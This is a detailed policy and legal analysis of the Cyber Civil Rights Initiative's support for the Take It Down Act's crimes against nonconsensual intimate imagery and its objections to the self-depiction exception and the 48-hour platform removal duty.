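# The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative's position on the Take It Down Act

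## CCRI and what the Take It Down Act does

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI), a US nonprofit that works for victims of image-based sexual abuse, supports the federal crimes that the Take It Down Act created on 19 May 2025, but wants Congress to correct one exception for people who appear in the images they share. It opposes the other half of the Act as written, which requires online platforms to remove a reported image within 48 hours.

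The Act deals with nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning nude or sexual images of an identifiable person, real or fabricated, shared without that person's consent. CCRI usually uses the term NDII, for the nonconsensual distribution of intimate images. It had asked Congress to make this a federal crime for more than a decade, and its president wrote much of the language that Congress adopted, so its objections to the rest of the Act drew more notice than they might have from a free speech group.

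### The organisation and its model statute

Holly Jacobs founded CCRI after becoming a victim herself while she was a graduate student in psychology. She tried several times to get help from law enforcement, without success. In August 2012 she launched End Revenge Porn, which became CCRI's first campaign, according to *Holly Jacobs*, a short biography from The Independent. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, is CCRI's president and directs its work on legislation and technology policy. She still held both posts in February 2026, when Kravitz and Holmes (2026) published a conversation with her, *Cyber Civil Rights Initiative*.

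Much of that work has been drafting laws. When CCRI began calling for new laws in 2013, only three states treated image-based sexual abuse as a crime; by May 2025, 49 did. Franks gave those figures in *Digital Forgeries, Real Felonies* (DiResta, Franks and colleagues, 2025), a podcast released between the House vote on the Act and the President's signature. Many of the states used a model law that CCRI had developed, but their definitions and penalties varied. Franks said that CCRI also wanted a federal crime, both for a single definition of the offence and for the deterrent effect of a federal charge.

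Franks first drafted a model federal statute in 2013. A version of it reached Congress in 2016 as the Intimate Privacy Protection Act, and members reintroduced it almost every year afterwards. In 2019 it became the SHIELD Act (Stopping Harmful Image Exploitation and Limiting Distribution). Representative Jackie Speier, a California Democrat, introduced that bill with Franks's help, according to a 2021 article, *Vawa shield act revenge porn first amendment questions*. The House passed SHIELD in March 2021 as an amendment to a bill renewing the Violence Against Women Act, and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative welcomed the vote. The renewal that became law in 2022 left SHIELD out and instead gave victims a federal right to sue. In July 2024 the Senate passed SHIELD as a standalone bill, but the House did not.

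The claim that Franks's language ended up in the Take It Down Act comes mostly from Franks herself, but it has good support. Williams (2025), in *Free Speech Advocates Express Concerns*, also traces SHIELD to CCRI's model legislation. The 2024 version of SHIELD also shares its central test with the Act's crime for real images of adults. The test is whether the person who shared the image knew, or should have known, that the person in it had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Franks said that CCRI had worked with several members of Congress on a separate provision for fabricated images, because it thought such images needed different wording, and that this provision too had "roughly speaking" made it into the Act. So had CCRI's preferred term, "digital forgery", which Franks likes better than "deepfake".

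### How the bill passed

Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. A case in Aledo, Texas, prompted the bill. A high school student there had altered photographs of classmates to make them look nude and posted them on Snapchat. The pictures stayed up for months, until Cruz contacted the company himself and it removed them within an hour. The episode partly explains why the bill, unlike SHIELD, set a removal deadline for platforms.

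The bill then moved as follows:

- **September 2024.** Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, blocked an attempt to pass it by unanimous consent. He negotiated changes to the list of services it would bind, and later became a co-sponsor.
- **December 2024.** The Senate passed it unanimously. House leaders put it into a large spending package, but Congress cut it from the slimmed-down version that averted a government shutdown, and the bill died with the session.
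- **January 2025.** Cruz reintroduced it as S. 146.
- **13 February 2025.** The Senate passed it again, by unanimous consent.
- **April 2025.** In the House, Representative Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed an amendment against false reports, which failed.
- **28 April 2025.** The House passed the bill by 409 votes to 2. The two were Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Eric Burlison of Missouri, both Republicans, as Privacy Daily's *House Passes Take It Down Act on Near-Unanimous Vote Despite Privacy Concerns* (2025) recorded.
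- **19 May 2025.** President Trump signed it.

Franks distrusted this sudden success. In the podcast she recalled that the earlier bills covered only real images and placed no duties on platforms, yet the American Civil Liberties Union and others still attacked them as too broad. When CCRI promoted legislation on deepfakes, most of the resistance came from Republicans, who suspected a crackdown on misinformation. The Take It Down Act was much broader, but it passed almost without opposition and was championed by the First Lady. Franks did not accuse the sponsors of bad faith, but she thought some of the bill's backers saw a political use for the removal duty. She also pointed out that Congress had dropped the bill in December "basically on Elon Musk's orders".

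Franks's fellow guests offered more ordinary explanations. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, noted that the December cuts had affected much more than this bill, including money for research on childhood cancer. He also thought that AI had changed the politics, because people were now hearing about fabricated images in their own schools. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, suggested that technology companies backed the bill because it would cost them less than rival proposals such as the Kids Online Safety Act. Conner seems right about December. Franks argued that victims had given moving testimony for years without changing anything, which is fair, but cheap tools for making such images were not available in 2016.

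### The two halves of the Act

The first half of the Take It Down Act adds seven offences to the Communications Act of 1934. Together they make it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, real or fabricated intimate images of an identifiable adult or child online without consent or with intent to harm. The offences took effect on the day of signing. CCRI objects to one of the exceptions, the self-depiction exception, which covers a person who possesses or publishes an intimate image of himself or herself.

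The Act covers "intimate visual depictions," a term Congress defined by borrowing from the 2022 statute that lets victims sue. A "digital forgery" is an intimate visual depiction of an identifiable person that someone created or altered with AI or other technology. The Act's criminal provisions use both terms, but its removal provisions use only "intimate visual depiction," so lawyers disagree about whether those provisions cover fabricated images.

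That second half binds "covered platforms". The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal summary for members of Congress, sets out who they are. A website, app or other online service counts if it serves the public and meets either of two conditions:

- it primarily provides a forum for content that its users post; or
- it publishes, curates, hosts or makes available nonconsensual intimate images in the regular course of its business.

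The second condition catches sites that specialise in such material, whoever supplies it. The Act exempts:

- providers of broadband internet access;
- email;
- sites and apps that consist mainly of material the provider has chosen itself, where any chat or comment function is incidental to that material or depends on it. A film streaming service would presumably qualify. A site in the business of publishing nonconsensual intimate images cannot use this exemption.

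The Act's listed exemptions do not include private messaging or cloud storage. The Act also sets no minimum size, so a small forum has the same deadline as Facebook.

A person who appears in an image, or someone with authority to act for that person, starts the process with a written request. To be valid it must contain:

- an identification of the image, and enough information for the platform to find it;
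- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the publication is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform to check this;
- the signature and contact details of the person or the representative.

The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and no later than 48 hours after receiving the request. Within the same 48 hours, it must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove any known identical copies. On an ordinary reading, this duty doesn't cover a cropped or re-edited version, so the victim would have to send another request. Each platform must also explain its procedure on its site in plain language.

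The Act protects a platform from any legal claim over removing an image in good faith because its publication appeared to be unlawful, even if the image turns out to have been lawful. It gives no such protection to a platform that examines a request, decides in good faith that the image is lawful and leaves it up.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. If a platform fails to "reasonably comply", the law treats the failure as a breach of a rule against unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC's power over such practices doesn't normally cover nonprofit organisations, but Congress extended it to them for this duty. Platforms had a year to prepare, and the duty began on 19 May 2026.

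### What CCRI said about the bill

CCRI stated its divided view before the House voted. PYMNTS's *House Passes 'Take It Down Act,' the First Major AI-Related Federal Regulation* (2025) quotes a March 2025 statement in which the group supported the criminal provision on authentic images but had "serious reservations" about the rules on reporting and removal. CCRI called speedy removal a "laudable" aim but said the removal provision was unconstitutionally vague, and unconstitutionally overbroad because it reached well beyond unlawful images. The Senate had already voted twice by then. Williams's article on the February vote quotes other critics and supporters at length and includes no statement from CCRI. But the group had been talking to the sponsors in private, and Franks said that it raised the self-depiction exception with them "repeatedly".

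CCRI issued its fullest statement when the House passed the bill. It welcomed the "long-overdue federal criminalization" of NDII but regretted that Congress had joined it to a removal provision "highly susceptible to misuse" and likely to be "counter-productive for victims". The Verge's story on the vote, *Take It Down Act heads to Trump’s desk*, quotes two predictions from the statement. Platforms close to the administration might feel free to ignore reports because they would not expect the FTC to pursue them, while platforms that tried to comply might face "a sea of false reports" large enough to threaten their survival.

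Press accounts differ by a day on when CCRI issued this statement. Gizmodo's *Activists Warn Newly Passed Bill to Combat Deepfakes Will Cause Online Chaos* gives Monday 28 April, while Williams (2025), in *A “Victory for Survivors” or “Bittersweet News”*, gives Tuesday. Monday is almost certainly right, because The Verge quoted the statement that day and Williams's article also places the House vote on Tuesday instead of Monday.

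Franks published her own post alongside it, calling the bill's passage "bittersweet". She was "gratified" that the bill used much of her 2013 model statute and much of her later language on sexually explicit forgeries. But she said it also contained "a poison pill", a removal provision so broad that it would probably hurt victims more than it helped them. On the podcast a week later, she explained that she used the phrase because she strongly supported the bill's criminal provisions and minded seeing them tied to a provision she thought both unconstitutional and harmful to the people it was meant to help.

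In its quoted statements from March and April, CCRI endorsed the bill's criminal provisions and attacked the removal provision, but did not ask Congress to vote down the whole bill. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Congress Moving Forward On Unconstitutional Take It Down Act*, reported that CCRI had said it "cannot support this bill", and Brown repeated the line in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions*. The Verge's *Trump signs the Take It Down Act into law* reported that CCRI said it "could not support" the Act because it might give survivors "false hope". Both phrases about support are the journalists' paraphrases. "Could not support" is a reasonable summary, since CCRI found half of the bill unconstitutional, but it is stronger than anything in CCRI's quoted statements.

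A smaller gap separates the organisation's written position from its president's. The March statement leaves room for a better-drafted removal duty. In May, Franks said she wanted Congress to repair the self-depiction exception and "just get rid of the takedown provision". She would rather Congress reform Section 230, which shields online services from most liability for what their users post, than write rules about how many hours a platform has to remove an image and which images count.

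## The crimes CCRI supports and the exception it opposes

### The elements of the crimes

The Take It Down Act created one offence for real images of adults and another for digital forgeries of adults. In the statute itself, U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the two are almost identical except on consent. A prosecutor has to prove all of the following:

| Element | Real image of an adult | Digital forgery of an adult |
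|---|---|---|
| Publication | The defendant knowingly published it through an online service | Same |
| Privacy or consent | The defendant knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone made or obtained the image | The person did not consent to publication |
| Earlier exposure | The person did not voluntarily expose "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting | Same |
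| Public concern | What the image shows is not a matter of public concern | Same |
| Harm | The defendant meant to cause harm, or the publication caused the person psychological, financial, reputational or other harm | Same |

Agreeing to the making of an image, or sending it to one other person, does not by itself establish consent to publish it. The offence covers a forgery only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic image of the individual, so it does not cover an obvious cartoon.

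Congress did not define "publish". The Congressional Research Service warned that a court might decide that emailing an image to one person is not publishing it. However, at least one federal court has read a different section of the Communications Act to cover direct messages. If a court found "publish" ambiguous, it might apply the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The missing definition could matter to victims because some abusers send images directly to a victim's family or employer.

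For images of minors, the prosecutor does not have to prove an expectation of privacy, a lack of consent or any harm, but must prove that the defendant intended to "abuse, humiliate, harass, or degrade" the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. The Act excludes material that already counts as child pornography under other federal laws, so these rules mostly cover nude images that do not meet that definition.

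The Act also punishes threats to publish, if the person makes them to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. The maximum prison terms are:

| Offence | Adult victim | Minor victim |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real image or a forgery | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a forgery | 18 months | 30 months |

A court can also impose a fine. When it convicts someone of publishing, it must order restitution and the forfeiture of the material, any proceeds and the equipment used.

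### Why forgeries have their own definition and name

On the podcast from DiResta and colleagues, Franks did not explain why fabricated images need their own wording, but the elements of the offences make the reason fairly clear. The offence for real images depends on the circumstances in which someone made or obtained the picture. That test suits a photograph taken in a bedroom but not a fake made from a public profile photo, which involves no private moment. The forgery offence therefore depends only on whether the person depicted consented to publication.

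CCRI dislikes the word "deepfake" partly because of its origin. Pascale (2023) recounts that in 2017 a Reddit user called "u/deepfakes" posted videos that put female celebrities into pornographic films, and the name, a blend of "deep learning" and "fake", came to be used for the technology. Franks objected to naming the abuse after a man who "kind of created this problem". She also thought "digital forgery" described the abuse more accurately.

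### The case for a federal crime

CCRI's argument starts from the differences between state laws. All 50 states now have criminal laws against distributing intimate images without consent, although sources from 2025 disagree about the number. Franks's figure of 49 was correct when the podcast came out on 6 May 2025. South Carolina, the last state without such a law, enacted one on 12 May (South Carolina General Assembly, 2025), a week before President Trump signed the federal Act.

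Those laws still vary a great deal, according to the state-by-state list kept by C.A. Goldberg, a law firm that represents victims. Arizona requires an intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce the person in the image, but Alabama does not. A man who sells pictures of a former girlfriend purely for money therefore commits this crime in Alabama but probably not in Arizona. South Carolina punishes disclosure with or without intent to harm, but much more heavily with it. South Carolina Public Radio (2025) reported a maximum of ten years for a repeat offender who meant harm and five for one who did not. Coverage of forgeries is even less consistent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk* counted 30 states with laws that explicitly covered sexual deepfakes.

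CCRI's remedy is a uniform federal definition. In its published answers to common questions, the group adds that online distribution often crosses state lines, which makes it hard for a state to prosecute. Section 230 also shields website operators from state criminal laws but not from federal ones. These are good arguments for federal jurisdiction but weaker ones for uniformity, because the Act leaves every state law in force, as the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* notes. Victims now have a federal definition in addition to the differing state ones, and those in Arizona gain more from it than those in Alabama.

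The claim about deterrence is less well supported. CCRI cites its own 2017 survey of adult social media users, which it says found that criminal penalties had the most potential to deter. That finding supports having a criminal law, which every state now has, but it does not show that a federal charge deters more than a state one. The federal maximum sentence of two years when the victim is an adult is also well below what South Carolina allows for repeat offenders. Any extra deterrence would have to come from the prospect of a federal investigation or from cases that states cannot prosecute.

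CCRI argues that a narrow law can satisfy the First Amendment. It relies mainly on an Illinois statute that it considers the closest state equivalent to the SHIELD Act, the earlier bill based on CCRI's model law. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld that statute in 2019, and the US Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2020. CCRI called this the "strongest possible indication" that such laws raise no significant constitutional issues. That is an overstatement, because a refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on it. The state court's decision is still good evidence that the offence covering real images is constitutional. It is weaker evidence for the offence covering forgeries, because the court upheld the law as a protection of intimate privacy and a fake discloses nothing private.

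CCRI also insists that the law should not depend on motive. In an explainer, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (2023) states that nearly 80% of perpetrators in its national study had no particular intent to harm. That figure presumably rests on what perpetrators said about themselves, and few people admit to malice. But the group also cites specific cases, including one in which a California Highway Patrol officer passed around pictures from an arrested woman's phone as part of a "game" among officers. The Act largely meets this concern for adults, because proof of actual harm can substitute for intent. The 2024 version of SHIELD had the same alternative, according to Inside Privacy's *U.S. Senate Passes SHIELD Act to Criminalize Distribution of Private Intimate Images*.

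### Objections to the crimes

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, would rather see existing laws enforced and improved. In its review of 2025, it cited 48 state laws, an outdated count, along with older laws on defamation, harassment and extortion. The correct number strengthens its case a little. But Congress cannot amend state statutes or make state prosecutors use them, so EFF's approach does not give it much of an alternative. The older laws also leave gaps. Defamation requires a falsehood, and a real image is not false. CCRI replies that most harassment laws require a pattern of conduct and an intent to cause distress, so they don't cover someone who posts an image once, for money. EFF directs most of its criticism at the removal duty and offers no detailed objection to the federal offences.

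The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and others objected to the earlier bills. By Franks's account, critics said those bills would ruin free speech, and even that the conduct should not be a crime. She is suspicious of critics who later accepted a broader bill, but accusing them of inconsistency does not answer their original objection. CCRI has a better answer in the exclusions for matters of public concern and voluntary public exposure, which remove many of the cases that would worry a civil liberties lawyer.

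Jess Miers, a law professor, doubts that the Act is so tightly drafted. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, she objects to convicting people who merely should have known that an image was private. She also sees a problem in the phrase "what is depicted". If it means the body parts or sexual acts shown, and not the particular image, anyone who has sold or publicly shared intimate pictures might lose the Act's protection altogether, including sex workers, who are especially exposed to this abuse. A court could avoid this result by tying the phrase to the occasion that the image records, but the text does not require it to.

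Miers's most serious criticism concerns minors. Existing child pornography law covers "sexually explicit conduct", which courts have read narrowly, and mere nudity usually does not qualify. The new offence covers nudity, so whether publishing a nude picture of a minor is a crime depends only on the publisher's purpose. Miers imagines a parent who shares a bathtub photo with a mocking caption, which a prosecutor might present as an attempt to humiliate. She also mentions a teenager's beach photo with a sarcastic comment, but that example fails unless the teenager is nude or engaged in sexual conduct. The bathtub photo is a fair test of the wording. A conviction would need proof of intent beyond reasonable doubt, and Miers accepts that the First Amendment ought to protect such cases, but a parent could still face an investigation.

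CCRI has argued that singling out particular motives can itself make a law constitutionally vulnerable, yet the Take It Down Act's offence on minors depends entirely on motive. The 2024 SHIELD Act used the same test. Franks nevertheless called the Take It Down Act's criminal provisions "very narrow" and "very clear", and better than those of most states. That description is reasonable for the provisions on adults but harder to defend for those on minors.

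### The self-depiction exception

Franks's one specific complaint about the crimes is that they exempt anyone who "possesses or publishes an intimate visual depiction of himself or herself" that shows that person nude or in a sexual act. She thinks the sponsors wanted to protect people who post their own nude selfies. But she thinks the clause also protects someone who publishes an image of themselves with another person, which makes it "a really terrible loophole". She said CCRI raised this repeatedly with the sponsors, but "for some reason" they did not fix it.

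Suppose a man knowingly publishes a video of himself having sex with a former partner, who never agreed to its publication. She had every reason to expect privacy, the video is of no public concern, and its publication harms her, so the elements of the offence are met. But on CCRI's reading, he is exempt because the video is also a depiction "of himself" engaged in sexually explicit conduct, though he would not be exempt if it showed only her.

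The exception would also permit some threats. The Act punishes a threat "to commit an offense", so if the Act allows the man to post the video, it also allows him to threaten her with posting it.

On a narrower reading, "of himself or herself" means of that person and nobody else. The man may show himself, but the exception gives him no right to show her, and he is guilty. Several things favour this reading:

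- Former partners who post private videos are an obvious target of the Act, and courts are reluctant to let an exception defeat a law's purpose.
- The removal half of the Act refers to an image that "includes a depiction of" someone. Congress evidently had words for a picture with several people in it, and did not use them here.
- Taken with complete literalness, the clause would exempt anyone who merely "possesses" a nude selfie, whatever he published of other people. No court would accept that, so some limit has to be read in.

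CCRI's reading of the wording is still the stronger one. The offence covers a depiction "of an identifiable individual", and that phrase must include images with other people in them, or the Act would not apply to this video. Courts generally presume that Congress uses terms consistently within an act. If the video is a depiction "of" her under the offence, it is hard to see why it is not also a depiction "of" him under the exception. The rule of lenity would also help him.

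The legislative history also supports this. The Senate's 2024 text of SHIELD, on GovInfo, had nearly the same self-depiction clause, but it applied only to distributions made "reasonably and in good faith". A man who posts a video to humiliate a former partner could hardly meet that condition. The Take It Down Act keeps the condition for disclosures to the police, in court filings and for medical purposes, but moves self-depiction to a separate clause that omits the condition.

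Congress could solve this problem by limiting the exception to images "in which no other identifiable individual appears". Restoring the good-faith condition would be a weaker fix, because a man who posted the video to boast or make money might argue that he meant no harm, and according to CCRI's figures most perpetrators would say the same. But the stricter wording would also deny the exception to a woman who published a recording of her own assault if her attacker were recognisable, and she would have to rely on the other elements and exceptions.

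The forgery offence contains the same clause, with "digital forgery" in place of "intimate visual depiction". Suppose a man uses a colleague's profile photo to generate a realistic video of the two of them having sex. He would be exempt under CCRI's reading but not under the narrower one. The loophole is arguably worse here, because any forger can add himself to a fake video, whereas he can appear in a real one only if he took part. He would have to show himself nude or in a sexual act, not just clothed in the background. The same amendment would close this loophole.

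Both men could still face state charges, and the former partner in the first example could sue under the 2022 federal statute. These options limit the harm, but they leave victims relying on the patchwork of existing laws that CCRI wanted a federal crime to supplement.

Nobody appears to have reported a case in which a defendant used the exception. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), published a year after the Act became law, warned that the exception might shield bad-faith actors in intimate relationships but gave no example. The lack of reported cases proves little, since a prosecutor who noticed the problem might not bring the charge.

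Franks said she had "a couple of reservations" about the criminal provisions but specified only this one. CCRI does not seem to have objected publicly to the other exceptions, though other critics have. Sylvia Lu, in a 2025 article from The Conversation reproduced by WordDisk, feared that people would pass off exploitation as medical, scientific or educational work. That risk looks smaller, because a defendant who relies on that exception must have acted reasonably and in good faith. In *Take It Down or Take It Too Far?*, Greeno (2025) complains instead that the Act's few exceptions do not go far enough.

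## CCRI's case against the 48-hour removal duty, and the replies

CCRI argues that the removal duty covers too many lawful images, may miss digital forgeries, and encourages false reports, which could delay removals for genuine victims. It is right about lawful images and false reports, but probably wrong about forgeries. Its concern about delay applies only to platforms that check requests before acting on them.

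### Lawful images

The Act's criminal provisions exclude images that are a matter of public concern or that show what a person voluntarily exposed in public. The removal duty has no such exclusions and covers any intimate visual depiction that someone published without the consent of a person in it. That term is broad. Willkie's *Congress Passes Take It Down Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists any depiction of an adult's genitals, pubic area or anus. Franks complained on the podcast from DiResta and colleagues that the duty has "none of the exceptions, none of the restrictions" of the criminal provisions.

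Suppose a woman joins a naked protest in a city street, and a bystander posts a photo of police dragging her away. The bystander commits no federal crime, because the woman chose to undress in public and the arrest is a matter of public concern. But she never agreed to have the photo published, so the Act's wording requires the platform to remove it if she asks.

EFF goes further than CCRI. When the House passed the bill, EFF described the duty as covering "potentially any images involving intimate or sexual content". That overstates the duty, which covers only images published without the consent of the person shown. A hurried platform might still remove an image published with consent, or one with no nudity, but the fault would be in how the platform handles requests.

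It is reasonable for the removal duty to require somewhat less than the crimes do. A conviction can mean prison, while a removal takes down one post, and it would be harsh to make a victim prove psychological harm on a web form. These reasons justify leaving out the proof of harm, but they don't explain why Congress also left out the exclusion for matters of public concern.

Supporters also had a constitutional defence. Axios' *Former Biden official works to squash deepfakes bill worries* (2025) described a memo that Slade Bond, a former Justice Department official, wrote for members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Bond argued that the First Amendment does not shield certain harmful content, such as child sexual abuse material, and that the bill had clear exceptions. His argument is stronger for the Act's criminal provisions than for its removal duty. The Supreme Court has never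 put intimate images of adults in the same category as child sexual abuse material, and the Act's exceptions for publishers appear only in the criminal provisions.

Franks thought overbreadth was the strongest constitutional challenge, though she also said the duty was too vague for platforms to know how to comply. A court can strike down a law as overbroad if it restricts a substantial amount of protected speech relative to the speech it may validly restrict. That argument is harder to win than her description of the text suggests. The Act's crimes will probably also cover most intimate images that people report honestly, and a court might decide that cases like the protest photo are too rare to justify striking down the whole provision.

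Franks called the removal duty a "poison pill", but the criminal provisions CCRI wanted should survive if a court strikes the duty down. Congress included a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the Act in force if one part is invalid.

### Digital forgeries

Franks also thought the duty would not cover forgeries, presumably by accident. The removal provisions use only the term "intimate visual depiction", which comes from a 2022 statute that she said refers to authentic images. Her reading has some logic, because a fake made from a profile photo shows the victim's face but a naked body that is someone else's or invented.

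The Act's wording suggests otherwise. It defines a digital forgery as "any intimate visual depiction" that meets certain conditions, so a forgery is one kind of intimate visual depiction. The Act also describes its offence for real images as involving "authentic" intimate visual depictions, and that adjective would be unnecessary if every such depiction were authentic. A rule that applies to both offences refers to consent to the creation of "the intimate visual depiction", without mentioning forgeries separately.

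The best counterargument is that Congress wrote separate offences for real images and forgeries and never amended the 2022 statute. The National Association of Attorneys General thinks courts might infer from this that victims can sue under that statute only over real images, but it also sets out the opposite reading, based on the Take It Down Act's definition of a forgery. A court could limit the 2022 right to sue and still apply the removal duty to forgeries, because the Act has its own definition of them.

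Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, tried to settle the question with an amendment in committee. It failed 22 to 28, according to Broadband Breakfast's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes House Commerce, But Not Without a Fight* (2025). The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *House Report 119-82* (2025) suggests that the vote was not a decision to leave forgeries out. In the report, the majority described the bill as requiring platforms to remove NCII, which it said included realistic computer-generated images. In a separate statement, the Democrats said the majority had refused amendments because it wanted to pass the Senate's exact text.

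The FTC also advises businesses that the Act covers digital forgeries. A court would not have to accept the agency's view, but the definition and the committee report support it, so CCRI's objection looks like the weakest of its complaints about the duty. Dingell's amendment would still have been useful because it would have spared victims any argument over the point.

### False reports and the comparison with copyright law

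CCRI and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, both compared the Act unfavourably with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). Under that law a copyright owner can ask a platform to remove material, and the person who posted it can reply with a counter-notice. The two laws differ as follows:

| Safeguard | DMCA | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the person requesting removal swears under penalty of perjury | That he or she has authority to act for the copyright owner | Nothing |
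| Liability for a knowingly false request | Civil liability for a material misrepresentation | None in the Act |
| The poster's formal reply | A counter-notice, partly under penalty of perjury | None |
| Restoring the material | The platform restores it after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues | The platform may restore it but has no duty to |

Franks, who said she was no expert on the DMCA, slightly overstated its protection when she told the podcast that complainants must swear to a good-faith belief in what they allege. The perjury clause covers only the complainant's authority to act, according to the wording quoted by Terms.Law, a legal information site. The complainant must also state that the notice is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. The poster has to swear to more, because a counter-notice must include a sworn statement of good-faith belief that the removal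 was a mistake, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*. The poster must also give a name, address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court.

The DMCA's safeguards have not worked very well. Loren (2011) argued that copyright owners could still use the system to silence critics, because platforms have a strong incentive to comply automatically. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Concerns Regarding the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a letter to senators signed by 12 organisations, made the same point and predicted at least as much censorship under the new law. CCRI is right that the Act has weaker protections than the DMCA, but copying the DMCA's would only partly solve the problem.

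A DMCA-style counter-notice could also hurt victims. Suppose a man posts a video of a former partner, she has it removed, and he swears that she consented. The platform would have to put the video back within 14 business days unless she sued him. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress said on the podcast that many victims do not want to go to court: "Sometimes they just want it down". A better rule would let the poster appeal while the image stays offline.

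A penalty for lying has fewer drawbacks. Conner noted that platforms have to balance deterring abuse against keeping reporting easy for people in distress, and a form full of perjury warnings might frighten off an honest victim. Congress could limit that risk by penalising only people who knowingly lie and by requiring platforms to explain this in plain language.

Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, offered an amendment to stop people from impersonating victims to file false requests. Williams reported that he called it a "common sense guardrail" against attempts to remove images that the people in them had agreed to publish. The Act requires a signature but doesn't make platforms check whose it is, so someone could pose as an adult performer and have her posts removed. The committee rejected the amendment by voice vote, then approved the bill 49 to 1.

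The amendment's defeat is weak evidence about its merits, because the majority had decided to keep the Senate's text. It did so because any change would have sent the bill back to the Senate, and the previous version had died while waiting for the House. Pallone still urged "unanimous support" for the bill on the House floor, according to the U.S. Congress record of the debate.

### Delays for genuine victims

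CCRI claims the duty could harm the people it is meant to protect. Franks expected "a torrent of bad faith complaints" and asked whether platforms would ever get to the genuine ones.

A hypothetical platform shows when this would happen. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests at once and has 48 hours to deal with them. Of these, 300 are genuine and 700 concern lawful posts. Its staff can check 500 in the time allowed. If they make no mistakes and the genuine requests are spread evenly through the queue, the results are:

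| What the platform does | Genuine images removed in time | Genuine images still online | Lawful posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes everything without checking | 300 | 0 | 700 |
| Removes an image only after checking it | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Checks 500 and removes the other 500 unchecked | 300 | 0 | 350 |

If the platform removes everything reported, no genuine victim waits, but every lawful post reported also comes down. Checking every request first would keep the lawful posts up, but the platform would miss the deadline for half the victims, and its backlog would grow by 500 requests every two days if requests kept arriving at the same rate. CCRI fears both harms, and a platform can reduce one by accepting more of the other.

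Most platforms have good reasons to remove too much. The FTC warns of civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, and the Act protects platforms that remove an image in good faith. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) pointed out on the podcast that a single post earns a platform very little. Platforms therefore seem more likely to remove lawful posts than to leave genuine victims waiting in long queues.

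The choice will vary between platforms. Conner thought small ones might take everything down, while large ones would rely on their existing systems. Facebook already bans most intimate imagery, so a mistaken removal there would often involve a post that broke its rules anyway. He expected lawful pornography and other consensual intimate images to be most at risk of mistaken removal, but thought companies specialising in such material might check requests more carefully. At those companies, false reports could delay removals for genuine victims.

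Software could ease the trade-off. If 500 of the false requests concerned pictures with no nudity, and software could reliably dismiss them, staff would have time to check the other 500 and neither harm would occur. But software cannot tell from a picture whether the person in it consented to its publication, so human reviewers would still have to handle a campaign of false reports against real pornography.

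### Filters and encryption

EFF shares CCRI's worry about false reports but puts more weight on censorship and privacy. It called the Act a "one-way censorship ratchet" because a platform gets no legal protection when it refuses a request it believes was made in bad faith. EFF expects the deadline to push platforms towards automated filters, which often flag lawful material.

The Act requires reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies", and a platform can find these with hashing, which turns an image file into a short digital fingerprint. Matching fingerprints is much more precise than using software to detect intimate pictures. The FTC suggests that platforms block removed images from returning and share their fingerprints with services such as StopNCII.org, so that other platforms can block them too. But if the original request was false, one bad decision could remove a lawful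 image from much of the internet.

The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also feared for end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. In a joint letter, they and the other signatories argued that the bill would either require providers to remove material they could not see or push them to scan messages before encryption. They asked the Senate to limit the duty to places where people post publicly. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, raised a similar concern in the Congressional Record (2024), although he did not oppose encouraging platforms to remove NCII on notice and did not block the bill.

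Providers have some defences under the Act's text. The duty applies only to an image "published" on a platform, and a provider could argue that a private message is not published. If it cannot open the message, it could also argue that it complies "reasonably". But the FTC lists messaging services among the platforms that the Act may cover, so the concern is more than theoretical. CCRI's quoted objections are mainly about vague wording and false reports, with little about encryption.

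### The case for the duty

Several groups that work with victims saw the duty as a major gain. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) called the Act "a victory for survivors" in *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes House, Heads to President's Desk* (2025). Omny Miranda Martone, a survivor of deepfake pornography who leads the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, reported being "elated". The National Network to End Domestic Violence also welcomed the law.

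Supporters' best argument for the 48-hour removal duty is speed. A prosecution may punish an abuser months after the images have spread, but it does nothing for a victim on the day she finds them. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce noted that the harm grows while images keep circulating. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law*, by the National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), describes abusive partners using intimate images as "tools of coercion, sextortion, and retaliation". Removing the images quickly takes away some of the power they give an abuser.

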